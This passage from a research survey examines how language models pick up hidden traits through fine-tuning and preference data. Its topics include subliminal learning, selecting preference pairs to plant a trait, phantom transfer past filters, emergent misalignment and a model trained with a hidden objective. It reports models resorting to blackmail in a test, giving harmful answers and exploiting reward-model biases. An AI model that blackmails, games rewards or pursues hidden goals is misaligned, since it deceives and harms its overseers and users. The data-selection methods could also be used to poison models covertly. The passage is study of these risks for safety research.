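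*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest ones. With the rate tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the student trained on 500,000 different lists.

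These results are a reason to be cautious about null results in general. The same data can change an opinion a great deal or not at all, depending on the amount of data and the training settings. A test can also miss the change if it uses the wrong system prompt or too narrow a question. For example, Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

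### Hidden signals in preference labels

In subliminal learning, a teacher model writes text, whereas a reward model only judges it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether judgments alone can pass on a hidden preference. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy acted as the judge, and the researchers calculated how much more probable each list became when a system prompt told the judge that it loved cats. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then tuned the neutral copy on these pairs with DPO.

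The judge's score is a log-ratio, like DPO's implicit reward, so the judge was in effect a reward model. It had a firm opinion about animals but was used to score only numbers.

Magistrali and colleagues compared the tuned model with one trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The model with the original labels was more likely than the swapped-label model to choose the judge's favourite animal on 82% of questions about cats and 96% about lions. The figure for pandas was 52%, close to chance. The paper's error margins match those expected from a sample of 50 questions, so they do not reflect how much the result would vary between training runs.

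Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a reward model passing on an opinion about something the tuning data never mention. It is still consistent with the argument that a reward model's scores on uncovered topics never enter an update, because the judge's preference for cats changed its scores for number lists, and those scores did enter the updates. A reward model's opinion about flags could reach a language model in the same way if it affected the scores for cover letters and Python code. The two models would probably have to share a base, which is common in practice but was not the case for Starling.

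The trace would be much weaker in ordinary tuning, though. Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the judge's neutral score, which removed almost everything except the effect of the cat prompt. An ordinary reward model's scores for two cover letters depend mainly on quality, length and tone, which would affect the scores much more than any opinion it has about flags.

Results were much worse when the prompted judge read two lists and stated which it preferred, as AI judges usually do. The model trained on its labels beat the swapped version on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. These figures are below 50%, so the labels mostly moved the model's preferences away from the judge's. A judge that had itself been trained to love the animal did better for lions and pandas but no better for cats.

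*Logit-linear selection*, the method of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), starts from existing preference data. It gives each pair, with preferred answer a⁺ and rejected answer a⁻, a weight

w = [log π(a⁺ | x, s) − log π(a⁻ | x, s)] − [log π(a⁺ | x) − log π(a⁻ | x)]

where s is a system prompt such as "You really love owls." If a model's log-probability gap between the two answers is 2.0 without the prompt and 2.3 with it, the weight is 0.3. The method keeps only pairs with high weights and runs DPO on them. The answers and the labels stay as they were, and only the selection is new.

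*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the selected pairs increased the chosen trait more than a random subset of the same data. The effect also appeared in student models other than the one used to select the pairs. Feng and colleagues found this effect with several ordinary datasets, including the HH-RLHF data that Bhatia and colleagues used.

Ordinary preference data therefore already contain pairs that push a model towards loving owls. In an unselected dataset, pairs that push the other way presumably cancel them out. This could fail if the pairs are selected with a consistent bias. A developer who uses one reward model to decide which pairs to keep might introduce such a bias by accident, although it would have to be strong to have as much effect as selecting pairs for a single trait.

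A stronger KL penalty may not protect opinions on topics outside the preference data. Feng and colleagues found that raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the transfer of a love of owls to the students, which barely acquired it at 0.02. They suggest that the penalty favours simple changes to the model, and that loving owls is a simple change. Kruzhilov showed that a small β also makes DPO's steps smaller, so weak training could partly explain the weaker transfer at low β. But Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, which should largely compensate.

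### Traits that survive filtering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied why filtering SFT data often fails to remove a trait. They looked at two traits of Gemini, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo, an open model, and varied only which model had written the answers. Both traits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the team used Olmo's original answers, which other models had written.

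The team then looked for the answers that caused each habit. For doubts about the date, they focused on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. The habit appeared when training used Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's answers to all the others, and it disappeared when the two sources were swapped. But dropping the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect on the habit. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

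Leaving a topic out of the training data thus had a very different effect from covering it with neutral examples. With no examples about dates, the student learned how to handle them from the rest of the teacher's answers. A model could plausibly acquire an opinion on an uncovered topic in the same way. The theorem about subliminal learning doesn't explain this result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting parameters.

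*Phantom transfer*, which Feng and colleagues also studied, is closer to the flag question. A teacher model is instructed to love the United Kingdom and then answers ordinary prompts. Filters remove every answer that refers to the country, including any in which an AI judge detects a subtle hint. A student model trained on the remaining answers still names the UK as its favourite country more often. The effect appears across model families. Feng and colleagues cite later analyses that attribute it to faint clues in the text, which people and AI judges can often spot once they know what to look for.

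Here the language model again learns by imitation, from many weak clues in full-length answers. A reward model could replace the teacher if it consistently scored answers with British spelling or references a little higher, and if the language model's own answers varied in these features. This would influence the model much less than imitating a teacher told to love the UK.

### Emergent misalignment and the idea of a general character

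Narrow training can also change a model's answers to broad questions about values. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Cloud and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and used the resulting model as a teacher. Student models trained only on its number lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The rate was about 8% for students trained on its correct solutions to maths problems, and below 1% for the controls.

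One explanation, which Google DeepMind's team discusses as the persona selection model, is that pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of writer, and later training selects the kind of assistant that would have produced the training answers, along with that assistant's other traits. For example, an assistant that secretly adds security holes to a user's code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would also give alarming answers about ruling the world.

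The best evidence that the model was inferring a character comes from a control condition. Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for educational purposes, and its students stayed close to the original model. The request should matter a great deal if the model infers a character, because someone who writes bad code for a lesson is being helpful, but it should make little difference if insecure code itself causes the broader change.

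There is also some evidence that the general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Feng and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and others, who added a KL penalty to get a model that misbehaved only in its training area. (Here the penalty limited the spread of a trait, whereas a larger β in DPO increased it. The difference may depend on which prompts the penalty covers, since DPO's applies only to the tuning data.) Nief and colleagues' results also fit a general change, since for most LoRA ranks a single direction in the learned update was enough to recover most of the animal preference.

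Google DeepMind's results are less favourable to the idea that a character explains these traits. The model's doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers in the data, which the team regards as mild support for a character. But doubts about the date, blackmail and negative emotion responded differently to the same changes in data, so no single "Gemini character" seems to explain all three. The team thinks blackmail may follow from a general readiness to role-play.

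The character hypothesis could also explain why some opinions on topics outside the preference data change and others don't. Preference tuning rewards a polite, helpful assistant. A character implies views on religion, authority or the treatment of minorities, but politeness doesn't imply that Japan has a better flag than Brazil. If tuning makes a model sound like, say, an educated American professional, its survey answers might move towards those of such people even if the data contain no survey topics, while its ranking of flags stays the same. This is speculative, but it would fit Ryan and colleagues' finding that chat models moved towards American opinion while their rankings of countries barely changed.

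Reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment too. Magistrali and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward on realistic training tasks became more broadly misaligned. Preference tuning could in principle do the same, since a reward model can give high scores to flattery or false confidence on almost any prompt. The resulting opinions would be those of a flatterer or a bluffer, and they need not match the opinions the reward model scores highly.

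### A model that learned what reward models favour

A model could also act on a reward model's preferences because it knows about them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues first taught a model about a list of biases that reward models supposedly have, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases on the list that it had not been trained to exploit. It had apparently learned to do whatever reward models favour, based on what it had read about them.

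This is almost transfer in the sense used here, because the model adopted preferences that its training had never rewarded. But the information about those preferences came from text the model had read, and reward at most gave it a reason to act on that information. A language model tuned with an ordinary reward model receives only scores for its own answers. It cannot look up which flag the reward model scores highest, so it would need to have read about that reward model. This is now plausible for a few public reward models, because papers such as Ryan and colleagues' describe which countries Starling RM scores highly, and later models may well train on those papers.
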